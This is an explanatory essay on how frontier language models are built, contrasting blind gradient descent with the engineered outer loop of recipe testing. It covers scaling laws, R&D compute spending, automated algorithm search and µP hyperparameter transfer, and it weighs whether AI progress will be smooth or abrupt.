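# Blind gradient descent inside an engineered development process, and which of the two shapes AI progress

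## How a frontier model is made: a training run inside a development process

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A procedure called gradient descent, not a person, sets their values. It starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges all of them in whatever direction improves the network's predictions at that moment. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are trained by the same procedure as small ones.

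People choose almost everything around gradient descent, including which text the network trains on, how large the network is, how its parts connect and how much each training step changes its weights. They compare these choices on small, cheap models before they pay for a large run, and when that run ends they revise the choices for the next model. Gradient descent is an inner search that adjusts the weights, inside an outer search in which people propose designs, test them and decide what to train at full size. Researchers disagree about which search accounts for the pace and pattern of AI progress, and that disagreement contributes to a larger one over whether AI will advance smoothly or in jumps.

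### Weights, loss and the update rule

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the training text, the network assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. Measured in bits, −log p is 1 when p is 1/2 and 3 when p is 1/8.

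Gradient descent lowers the loss with a one-line rule:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights and L(θ) is the loss at those weights. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if only that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the standard version, described in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the computer calculates the slopes on a small batch of the data, takes a step, and moves on to the next batch.

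The plain gradient descent rule uses the slope of the loss but doesn't measure its curvature, as a network with one weight shows. Let the loss be θ²/2, so that the slope at θ is θ, and start at θ = 10. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the update lands on 9 and the loss falls a little. With a learning rate of 1, it lands on 0, the minimum. With 2.5, it lands on −15, then 22.5, then −33.75, and the loss grows without limit. The starting slope is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to work out which learning rates are safe. That depends on the curvature λ. For a quadratic loss like this one, training converges only if η is between 0 and 2/λ. Lavie and colleagues note that in a real network the curvature differs enormously between directions and changes during training.

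The rule therefore uses only the local slope. It contains no estimate of where the weights will be a thousand steps later and no description of any skill the developers want. Practical optimizers such as Adam add running averages of recent slopes, which steady the path and give each weight its own step size, but these averages only summarize slopes already computed. Any planning comes from outside the rule, such as a preset schedule that raises the learning rate at the start of the run and lowers it towards the end.

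Gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a poor solution, though in theory it should. The loss of a deep network, pictured as a landscape over all its weights, is full of hollows, plateaus and saddle points (places that slope down in some directions and up in others), and a purely local procedure would be expected to stop in the first poor hollow it reaches. Lavie and colleagues offer two partial explanations. When there are very many weights, bad hollows seem to be rare and saddles are the main obstacle, and the random variation from batch to batch helps the weights move off them. Networks with far more weights than training examples also seem to have large connected regions of low loss, so many different paths lead to good solutions. The mathematical proofs cover much less than what engineers see working, and confidence in gradient descent rests mostly on its record.

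### Recipes and generations

A recipe is everything developers fix before a run starts: the architecture (the layout of the network), the mixture of data, the optimizer, the split of compute between model size and amount of data, and the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that people or their tools choose and the network does not learn.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives an unusually full training recipe. Beam has 52 layers, 49 of which each contain 256 alternative blocks, called experts. Each token passes through only eight experts in each of these layers, so about 23 billion of the model's 501 billion weights are active on any one token. English web pages make up 35% of the training tokens, code another 35%, and science, technology and mathematics 24%. The run passes over 13.7 trillion distinct tokens an average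 of 1.7 times. The learning rate rises for 3,547 steps to a peak of about 0.00076, then falls to a thousandth of that. Reflection's figures imply about 50 million tokens per update and, if the batch size held constant, some 470,000 updates. These updates make up the entire inner search in pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text.

A smaller recipe fits in a short configuration file. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) prints one for a test model of about a billion weights. It specifies a data mix of 70% educational web text, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics, a peak learning rate of 0.0005, and 20,000 training steps.

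Two runs of the same recipe differ if they start from different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. A different seed leads training along a different path through the landscape to a slightly different final loss, which makes it harder to tell whether a change to the recipe helped. Reflection's team found that they could distinguish a change from the noise of seeds and sampling only if it altered the compute needed to reach a given loss by more than 5%.

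Pretraining is now only part of the recipe. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and gradient steps make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is still gradient descent, with a different target. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs) in just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, over more than 100 million attempts.

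Each full pass through the outer loop produces one model generation, which may be a single model or a family of sizes. A new generation inherits mostly the recipe, since pretraining usually starts again from random weights. According to Hugging Face's team, Meta started Llama 3 from the design of Llama 2, Alibaba's Qwen team based its first models on Llama's architecture, and Moonshot used DeepSeek-V3's expert layout for Kimi K2. Releases and generations do not match one to one. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, presumes that OpenAI built its o1 and o3 reasoning models on GPT-4o or a smaller version of it, adding between 1% and 30% of the original compute.

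### The outer loop

The loop starts from a baseline, a recipe that already works. Hugging Face's rule is "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." To test a proposed change, such as a different optimizer or more code in the training data, the team trains one small model with the change and another without it, holding the rest constant. If the change helps, it joins the baseline, and the next proposal has to improve on the updated baseline.

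Developers test changes on small models because trying, say, fifty learning rates at full size would be too expensive. As Lavie and colleagues remark, they train a large language model only once. Reflection tested each proposed change on a series of models of increasing size, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active weights. Periodically, the team combined several successful changes and trained the next larger model to check that they still worked together. The team then extrapolated from these results to the size it wanted and committed to one run. Beam's loss matched the extrapolation after a four-order-of-magnitude increase in compute.

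After the large run, developers evaluate the model on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other abilities. They use the results to develop the next round of proposals, with the new model's recipe as the baseline.

Developing a model is messier than accounts of finished models suggest. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, Hugging Face's team ran more than a hundred small comparisons over about a month, found that some promising changes did not work at larger scale, and still had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem the tests had missed. The development process is also no longer purely human work. OpenAI's researchers are handing more and more work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the researchers' use of such agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly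 every month as of October 2026.

### The scaling law

Extrapolating from small runs to a large one is possible because, for a fixed recipe, loss falls with compute along a regular curve. Reflection's team write it as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The constant c is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the run. The other term, aC^b, is the reducible loss. Since b is negative, it shrinks as C grows.

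If b = −0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.794, a cut of about 21%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 37%, and halving it takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute. These are poor returns by most standards, but they are predictable, so a company can plan a very expensive run around them. By the same arithmetic, if a better recipe lowers a by 10% and leaves b and c unchanged, the old recipe would need 0.9^(−10), or about 2.9, times the compute to match it.

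Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens it processes, so developers also have to decide how to divide the available compute between the two. If loss falls equally steeply with each, the best choice is to increase both by the same factor. With a hundred times the compute, developers would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data.

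A scaling law is a fitted curve, and Lavie and colleagues warn that its exponent can shift with the way engineers clean the data. Even the power-law form, they add, may be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives. A more important limitation here is that the curve describes loss, which is an unreliable guide to skill. Hugging Face's team point out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopaedia prose is easier to predict, not because the model is more capable. Loss and skill can diverge even when the data stay the same. *ArchSpace* (2026) studied recipes for models with about a billion weights. In one sweep of learning rates and batch sizes, every pretraining run finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the lowest loss and the highest score on the main benchmark suite came from different recipes.

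### Where the compute goes

The large run that produces a released model takes up a surprisingly small part of a developer's research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives its authors' own views, compares three companies.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
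| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out.

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their filings to list shares in Hong Kong. To estimate the share spent on final runs, Denain and Wu took the models each company released in a window shifted one quarter later and estimated the operations used to train each one. They converted operations to dollars by dividing by the number a chip can do in an hour at a realistic rate of use, then multiplying by the hourly price. On their assumptions for pretraining (chips running at 15% to 35% of peak speed, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), a run of 10^24 operations could cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million,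 so they drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain quantities and reported the spread.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video generator, which accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. Estimates for that model range from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them.

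The OpenAI number is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last months of 2024. It also had to assume that a $1 billion research item covered half of a cost spread over two years. For GPT-4.5, it used ranges of cluster sizes, running times and prices, which give $130 million when multiplied at their low ends and $1.2 billion at their high ends.

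Final runs probably take a larger share of the computing operations than of the money, because experiments leave chips idle more often through waiting, failed jobs and debugging. Three companies are also a small sample. Denain and Wu expected firms behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, since they can copy what works, but only MiniMax fits that; Z.ai does not. The split can be very different for a project that starts from a proven recipe. Hugging Face's main run for SmolLM3 used 276,480 of the project's 437,760 GPU-hours, or 63%.

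Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to research and development and half to serving users. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Neither source separates final training runs from experiments.

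Most of the money in the table goes to the outer loop, but spending measures effort, not how much each level contributes to progress. A company could run a thousand experiments that yield nothing and owe its whole gain to a larger final run, or it could owe most of the gain to one cheap experiment. The split also doesn't separate the two levels cleanly, because nearly every experiment on a recipe is itself a small training run that uses gradient descent.

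### Smooth or abrupt progress

People who expect AI to improve smoothly think each generation will be a modest step beyond the last, giving developers and governments warning and time to adjust, while people who expect jumps doubt that the warning will come. Both the training run and the development process around it could produce either pattern. The scaling law makes training look smooth, but a skill can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Lavie and colleagues report that in some simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, a sharp threshold in the ratio of data to weights separates patterns the network can learn from those it cannot. In the development process, hundreds of tested changes worth a few percent each add up to steady progress, whereas a single new recipe that makes better use of existing chips and data would look like a jump. The dispute is over which level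 determines how fast and how evenly models improve from one generation to the next, and which skills improve.

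## What makes a search blind, and what makes it design

In practice, blind search and design differ in degree. Engineers keep plenty of changes they can't explain, and gradient descent has more information about its next step than a random mutation does. People who think gradient descent sets the course of AI progress often compare it to evolution and call both blind, while people who credit the development process tend to call that process engineering or design.

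In any search, a person or a program picks the next change to try. Three questions about that searcher help to place it:

- Does it have an account of why a change should help?
- Can it predict the result of a change that it hasn't tested?
- Can it choose what counts as better?

A search is fully blind if all three answers are no, and it is design in the fullest sense if all three are yes. Most methods that produce AI models fall somewhere in between.

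| Search | Account of why a change helps | Prediction of untested results | Choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None | None | None |
| Gradient descent | None | Only for small steps | None; people write the loss |
| Random search over hyperparameters | None | None | None; people pick the score |
| AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary search over learning algorithms | None | None | None; people pick the tasks and the score |
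| A rule derived from theory | Yes | Yes, where its assumptions hold | Yes |
| An engineer's hunch, kept only because the loss fell | Weak or missing | Weak | Yes |

Natural selection is the standard example of a blind search. Mutations happen whether or not they would be useful, selection acts only on organisms that already exist, and nobody picked reproduction as the goal.

Gradient descent does better on prediction. The slope at the current weights can be used to predict how the loss will change after a small step in any direction, including directions that training never takes. For larger steps, the prediction can be badly wrong. Take the one-weight network with loss θ²/2 again, starting at θ = 10, where the loss is 50 and the slope is 10. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight by 1, so the predicted fall in loss is 10, and the actual fall is 9.5. A learning rate of 2.5 moves the weight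 by 25, so the predicted fall is 250, but the loss rises by 62.5.

Evolution and gradient descent are mathematically close. Daniel Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* shows that a line of descent under mutation and selection follows a noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. Natural selection does this through births and deaths, without computing a slope, whereas backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in a single backward pass through the network.

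Random search over hyperparameters lacks even that local forecast. A program might draw fifty learning rates from a range, train a small model with each and keep the best. The first forty-nine results don't affect the fiftieth draw. The only informed choice is the range, which a person sets.

Theory shows that gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/λ. In the one-weight example λ is 1, so an engineer can rule out a learning rate of 2.5 without running anything, because a step that large would end further from the minimum than it began. Real networks aren't quadratic, so the rule can fail on them, but then the engineer knows which assumption to suspect. The rules for carrying hyperparameters from a small model to a large one are also derived from theory.

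It is harder to say whether an engineer working from a hunch is searching blindly or designing. Suppose she adds a normalization step because it feels right, sees the loss fall and keeps it. She can't say why it worked or whether it will still work in a model a hundred times larger. But she drew the idea from experience, so it had a better chance of working than a random mutation, and she can change her goal, for example by deciding that coding ability matters more than loss.

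An accurate prediction can also leave a result unexplained. Reflection forecast Beam's loss accurately with a fitted curve, but the curve doesn't explain why its exponent has the value it does.

### A blind search that rediscovered gradient descent

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested how far a search for learning algorithms can go using only basic mathematical operations. Each algorithm was a short program with separate parts for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from each labelled example. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The list left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

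The search normally starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle the computer removes the oldest program, picks a few others at random, copies the best of them and alters the copy at random. It may insert or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole part or change one argument.

Good programs are rare in this space. For linear regression, about the simplest learning problem, only one random program in 10 million was acceptable. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random sampling on that problem. On nonlinear data, random sampling found no acceptable programs.

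Small "teacher" neural networks labeled the nonlinear data, so a solution was known to exist. When the search used a single task, the winning program copied the teacher's prediction function and hard-coded its weights. Hard-coding stopped working when the search used many tasks, up to a hundred, each with different teacher weights. The search then produced a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, which no one had programmed in. Its code sends the error backward through the layers (backpropagation) and updates the weights.

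However, the researchers had helped in that experiment by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part to match the known solution. They later lifted these limits and searched on small tasks from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled images. The best evolved program distinguished between pairs of image classes with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network with equal tuning. It added noise to its inputs, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and summed the weights from every training step, all of which resemble techniques people had already invented.

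The evolved programs also suited the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a form of noise that discourages memorizing, compared with none of 30 with 800 examples. With shorter training, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that declines over time, compared with 3 of 30 with longer training.

Real and colleagues had to work out the explanations afterwards. They removed redundant instructions, looked for code that recurred in independent runs, and then deleted or transplanted it to see what happened, much as biologists knock out a gene. This did not always produce an explanation. On tasks with all ten image classes, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate from a transformed average of the weights, and they report that they do not know why.

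The choice of instructions also ruled out some discoveries. Programs handled one example at a time, so the search couldn't find batch normalization, a standard technique that needs several examples at once.

### Trial and error in the outer loop

Much of the development process works the same way. Hugging Face's rule is to select only changes that pass a test, and a change can pass without anyone knowing why. In *disco rl*, Google DeepMind researchers Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) similarly describe designing reinforcement learning rules by hand as a laborious process of trial and error, guided by experiment, theory and intuition.

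Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) show how poorly a blind search can do in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Looking for a better optimizer, they first sampled more than two million random programs, and the best was still much worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer. They then started an evolutionary search from AdamW. They tested each candidate by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

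The winning program contained an arcsine and several other oddities, and was simplified into an optimizer called Lion. Lion moves every weight by the same amount, choosing the direction only from the sign of a running average of gradients. It cut pretraining compute on one large image dataset by up to a factor of five, but on some large language datasets its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant.

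Many candidates did well on the small test models and badly on larger ones. In half of 50 search runs, the score on a task about 500 times larger began to fall early on, while the score on the small tasks kept rising. The search had no information about why a change helped, so it couldn't distinguish tricks that suit small models from those that suit models in general. Chen and colleagues had to add a separate round of tests on larger models to tell them apart.

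Language-model agents now run parts of the outer loop. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent searched for ways to select pretraining documents, testing each one by training a small GPT-2 model on the resulting selection. After a few hundred steps, it had found recipes that beat human-designed ones and carried over to several other model sizes. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) form hypotheses, edit the code and read the results, and people don't choose any of the trials once the search starts.

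Such agents are less blind than AutoML-Zero, because their proposals draw on the text about machine learning that a language model was trained on. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the models' ideas often went beyond adjusting hyperparameters, and a search that built on earlier results beat one that generated the same number of ideas and took the best. But people still choose the score that the search optimizes. The agents' understanding also had clear limits in mid-2026. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) cites an evaluation in which frontier agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a GPT-2-sized model, even with detailed hints.

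### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) makes the best-known argument that AI development is more like design than evolution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can handle intellectual tasks as broadly as people can. Byrnes calls gradient descent the "outer algorithm" because it edits the trained model, which he calls the "inner algorithm". His outer algorithm is separate from the outer loop in which people test recipes.

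Byrnes splits the evolution analogy into three ingredients:

- "Outer + Inner": people run an automated search, and the search finds another algorithm, as evolution found the human brain.
- "Outer As Lead Designer": the search does most of the real design work. The trained model might, for example, contain a planning procedure that none of its makers knows about.
- "Inner As AGI": the trained model is the whole AGI, and can tackle a new problem without any further help from the search that made it.

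He expects that AGI might involve any two of these ingredients but doubts that it will involve all three. The second matters most here, and it is roughly that nobody involved can answer the explanation question. Tuning a learning rate automatically doesn't meet it, because a person wrote the algorithm and understands how it learns.

Byrnes gives several reasons for doubt, one of them historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they used what he calls the usual engineering approach rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. That approach includes theory, borrowed tools and a good deal of trial and error, but he claims that engineers still do most of the designing.

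Another reason is that automated search suits an algorithm that takes little compute to run and is too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and it must capture details such as the shape of a truck. A learning algorithm is a poor fit because it can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rests on a few general principles.

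The time and compute each trial takes also limit how much a search can learn. Suppose each trial trains a full model for weeks, and the search records only whether the new version beat the old one. Each trial then yields at most one bit of information, so a hundred trials yield at most a hundred bits. Byrnes thinks that is enough to choose settings within a human-made design but far too little to invent a new kind of learning from nothing.

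He also expects a speed penalty. A search that can only arrange matrix multiplications might use them to build a crude imitation of computer memory, which could run orders of magnitude slower than real memory. This argument is weaker. One commenter replied that developers can pick an architecture that suits the hardware, and guessed that the overhead for nearly any useful algorithm would be well under tenfold.

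In place of the evolution analogy, Byrnes proposes that the human genome corresponds to the training code. The two comparisons line up as follows.

| In humans | If gradient descent is like evolution | If the genome is like the training code |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | The engineers who write the code |
| Genome | The trained weights | The training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the trained model works out as it runs | The training run |
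| How an adult thinks and acts | What the model finally outputs | The trained model |

He supports the right-hand column by comparing sizes. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections, so a person must learn nearly everything they know after birth. He later conceded that estimating stored information from the number of connections is very uncertain, though he thinks the conclusion still holds. Training code is likewise tiny compared with the weights it produces.

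### Has automated search already invented learning algorithms?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, called the argument close to a straw man in a comment under Byrnes's post. He listed work missing from it, including AutoML-Zero and the evolving populations of agents used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. He also cited a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that adjusts each estimate of future reward toward the estimate made a moment later.

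Byrnes replied that searches of this type are slow, so they yield few bits of information. To run the algorithm from the 2021 paper, he would write thousands of lines of code from human knowledge, then add the one piece the search had found, a loss function of at most 104 bits. That is enough to store 13 letters. The researchers had designed the search space to include temporal-difference learning because they already knew the method was good, and they could also explain the result.

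The reply works well against that example but less well against AutoML-Zero, where the search produced the setup, prediction and learning code, and the people who ran it could not explain one of its recurring tricks. But the winning programs were short, the tasks were tiny, and the best result beat a two-layer network by less than two percentage points. AutoML-Zero shows that blind search can invent a learning algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence that blind search can invent one that people couldn't.

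Later work is harder for Byrnes to set aside. In 2021 he noted that, as far as he knew, no attempt to discover learning algorithms automatically had produced state-of-the-art results. Oh and colleagues have since produced such results with an automatically discovered learning rule, DiscoRL. The rule is encoded in a neural network that starts out random. Many agents learn different games using the rule, and the computer works out how to change it so that the agents would have done better. The finished rule matched or beat leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games that played no part in its discovery.

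The process had far more than a hundred bits to work with. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure with smaller agents, puts the play needed for an early version of the rule at about 34.2 billion steps across 57 Atari games. DiscoRL also got a gradient for the rule's own weights, whereas an evolutionary search gets only a score. People still designed the agents, the training games and the discovery procedure. The agents were small enough to train hundreds at a time, so the cost argument still holds for pretraining a frontier model, where one trial takes weeks and thousands of chips.

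Several commenters raised a different counterexample: GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Gradient descent produced that ability without anyone writing the procedure behind it. Byrnes accepts that this is a kind of learning but doubts that it is the right kind to make an AGI without further training. He says the evolution analogy would work best for a model that already has broad knowledge and can extend it without limit.

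The two sides also read "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, differently. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation beat methods that rely on human expertise. Byrnes takes this as advice against writing facts about the world into a program, and points out that every success in the essay is a learning algorithm written by people. Grimmer applies the lesson to learning algorithms too, and thinks an engineer who writes the optimizer by hand repeats the mistake of the researchers who wrote grammar rules by hand.

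### What each comparison implies about progress

If gradient descent corresponds to evolution, a training run is a little like the history of a species. Its abilities would be whatever an unplanned search happened to reach, and engineers would have little idea what the next run would produce. An abrupt gain, like the one that separated humans from other apes, would be a real possibility. This analogy lies behind the "sharp left turn", the conjecture that an AI's abilities could suddenly spread far beyond the situations in which its safety training works. Byrnes reviewed that conjecture in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) but considered human evolution a poor analogy.

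If engineers play the role that evolution played, a training run is more like one childhood. The next generation of models differs because engineers changed the code, the data or the size of the model, and they know what they changed. That makes the source of a gain easier to trace, but it doesn't make gains smooth. Byrnes says nothing like GPT-3 existed in 2015 because no one had yet invented the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models use. He expects further inventions of that kind, and any of them could produce a jump.

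Improvement with an almost unchanged recipe is harder to fit into Byrnes's comparison. One commenter pointed out that trained models had improved enormously while the algorithms that train them had changed very little. Byrnes answered that the Transformer and several other inventions of the previous decade were important changes that came alongside the growth in scale. Both observations are true, and the disagreement is over how large the algorithmic changes were relative to scale. In Byrnes's comparison, a much larger run of the same recipe is a bigger brain with a longer childhood and nearly the same genome. Engineers choose the size of the run, but gradient descent produces the extra ability.

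### "Grown, not crafted"

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, draw the line between the two levels in a different place. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter titled *Grown, Not Crafted*. In the online supplement, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they grant that AI engineers know a great deal about the growing process. Engineers write readable code, run experiments and learn many subtle tricks that make models more capable. But Soares and Yudkowsky say that engineers know little about how the resulting numbers produce behaviour, and that most never look.

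This claim about understanding one model is largely correct, but it doesn't imply that progress from one model to the next is unpredictable. Farmers forecast harvests without knowing much about plant chemistry, and Reflection forecast Beam's loss without knowing what any of the model's weights did.

Engineers' ignorance matters more for a model's skills than for its loss. An engineer can't use the weights of today's model or a smooth forecast of loss to determine what a successor ten times the size will be able to do. She has to train the successor and test it.

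Soares and Yudkowsky also give people more influence over which skills improve than the word "grown" might suggest. In their description, people demand that an AI become able to do something new, and gradient descent stumbles on a way that mostly works. People who train a model on programming tasks have good reason to expect it to get better at programming, but they don't know what method it will use or what else it will learn.

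Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, expects this to continue, since the fastest route to stronger systems will probably reveal little about how they work. He also predicts, though he says this is a guess, that if researchers did come to understand the inside of a model, they would find a mess of coincidences and inefficient workarounds, and that clearing it up would make the model more capable. If so, existing models have unused ability, and progress in understanding them could cause a jump in capability.

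A commenter on the essay objected that Soares treats data, compute and model size as bulk commodities whose details don't matter to the people who build with them. The commenter's example was again the Wright brothers, who started from published tables of aerodynamic measurements, found many of the numbers wrong, and built their own database from experiments with gliders and models. Engineers who measure how recipes behave are doing similar work, and they can predict a good deal from the results even without a theory of what goes on inside the AI model.

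## Setting hyperparameters on a small model and carrying them to a large one

Developers train a frontier model at full size only once, so they have to choose its learning rate from tests on small models. But with the usual network setup, the learning rate that works best for a small model is wrong for the large one.

A learning rate tuned on a small model can fail on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers at widths (units per hidden layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the rate that suited the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one, when training worked at all. Language models have the same problem. EleutherAI, an open research group, compared the learning rates that developers had settled on for GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher, Chinchilla and Turing-NLG,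 and those rates also change with width. The developers had found them through expensive manual tuning.

Engineers can deal with this in two ways. They can find the best rate at several small sizes, fit a curve and extend it to the large size. Or they can change how they set up the network, so that the best rate stays the same as the network grows. Yang and colleagues took the second approach with a set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or µP.

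### Why a wider network needs smaller steps

A unit in a hidden layer takes the outputs of the n units in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every input x has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights are random, some positive and some negative, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Engineers usually start with weights of about 1/√n, which keeps h at about 1 however wide the network is.

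Once training starts, the terms no longer cancel. The Adam optimizer divides each weight's average slope by the slope's typical size, so every weight moves by about η, the learning rate, whether its slope is steep or shallow. If a lower h would reduce the loss, Adam lowers the weights on positive inputs and raises the weights on negative ones. Each of these changes pushes h down, so all n of them add up:

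size of the change in h ≈ n × η

At the same learning rate, each hidden unit in a network twice as wide shifts twice as far per step. To keep the shift constant, the learning rate has to fall in inverse proportion to the width.

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a width of 256, one step shifts h by about 0.026, or 2.6% of its size. At a width of 8,192, the same rate shifts h by about 0.82, which is nearly as large as h itself. Because the network is 32 times wider, dividing the rate by 32 brings the shift back to 0.026.

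Lowering the rate 32 times for the whole network would make the embedding learn 32 times too slowly. The embedding, a language model's first layer, stores n numbers for each token and looks them up. It doesn't sum over the width, so each number moves by about η at any width, and the embedding's learning rate should stay the same as the network gets wider. A single learning rate for a very wide network is therefore a compromise between hidden layers that change too fast and an embedding that barely learns.

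The output layer sums over n hidden units, so its learning rate also has to fall as 1/n. Its starting weights need to be smaller too. Each training step moves every hidden unit in the direction that lowers the loss, given the output weights, so the n movements add up at the output. If the output weights start at about 1/√n, the output shifts by an amount that grows as √n, whereas starting them at about 1/n keeps the shift the same at every width.

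µP combines these rules. An engineer picks a base width at which µP and the usual setup coincide, and the two differ more and more as the network widens. With a base width of 256, the settings change as follows.

| Layer | Learning rate at 256 | Learning rate at 8,192 | Typical starting weight at 256 | Typical starting weight at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embedding) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
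| Hidden | 0.0001 | 0.0000031 | 0.0625 | 0.011 |
| Output | 0.0001 | 0.0000031 | 0.0625 | 0.0020 |

µP also changes how transformers compute attention. Attention layers score how well pairs of vectors match, and engineers usually divide the score by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. That scaling suits unrelated vectors, but training makes the paired vectors correlated, so µP divides by d instead.

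µP is called "maximal" because it sets each layer's steps as large as they can be without the network's outputs growing out of control. Steps that are too small can leave a very wide network in what Lavie and colleagues describe as a "lazy" regime, in which its weights barely move and its internal representations stay very close to their random starting values.

### Tuning a 40-million-weight model for a 6.7-billion-weight run

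In the resulting procedure, µTransfer, researchers set up the large model with µP, tune a smaller version of it called the proxy model, and copy the proxy's hyperparameters to the large model without further tuning.

Yang and colleagues first tried the method on a translation model with 40 million weights, using a proxy a quarter as wide. The same compute was enough for 64 trials on the proxy or 5 on the full model. Tuning on the proxy gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. When they copied settings from the small model to the large one under the usual setup, training diverged.

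Next they tuned BERT, an older type of language model. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy with 13 million weights, using about as much compute in total as one training run of the 350-million-weight BERT-large. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe. The same search also supplied the settings for the smaller BERT-base, because under µP one proxy can be used to tune a family of models of different sizes.

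The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. Its proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, 168 times fewer. Yang and colleagues ran a random search over hyperparameters on the proxy, then trained the large model once with the winning settings. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, enough for about twelve full-length runs of the proxy. The search was as blind as any random search, but they used theory to carry the winning settings to a model 16 times as wide.

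The model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a baseline rerun with GPT-3's original hyperparameters, and performed about as well across the evaluations as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. Some of the gain over the baseline may have come from differences other than the hyperparameters. The baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the µTransfer model needed higher-precision arithmetic to stop it diverging. Yang and colleagues lacked the compute to repeat the baseline at the higher precision.

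### Depth, batch size and length of the run

The mathematics behind µP covers width. Yang and colleagues also copied settings across depth, batch size, length of text and training time, but they had only experimental evidence that this worked. Transfer was generally successful when the proxy had at least a width of 256, four layers, a batch size of 32 and 5,000 training steps. The best size for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks, and transfer across depth failed altogether for one common arrangement of the Transformer's layers.

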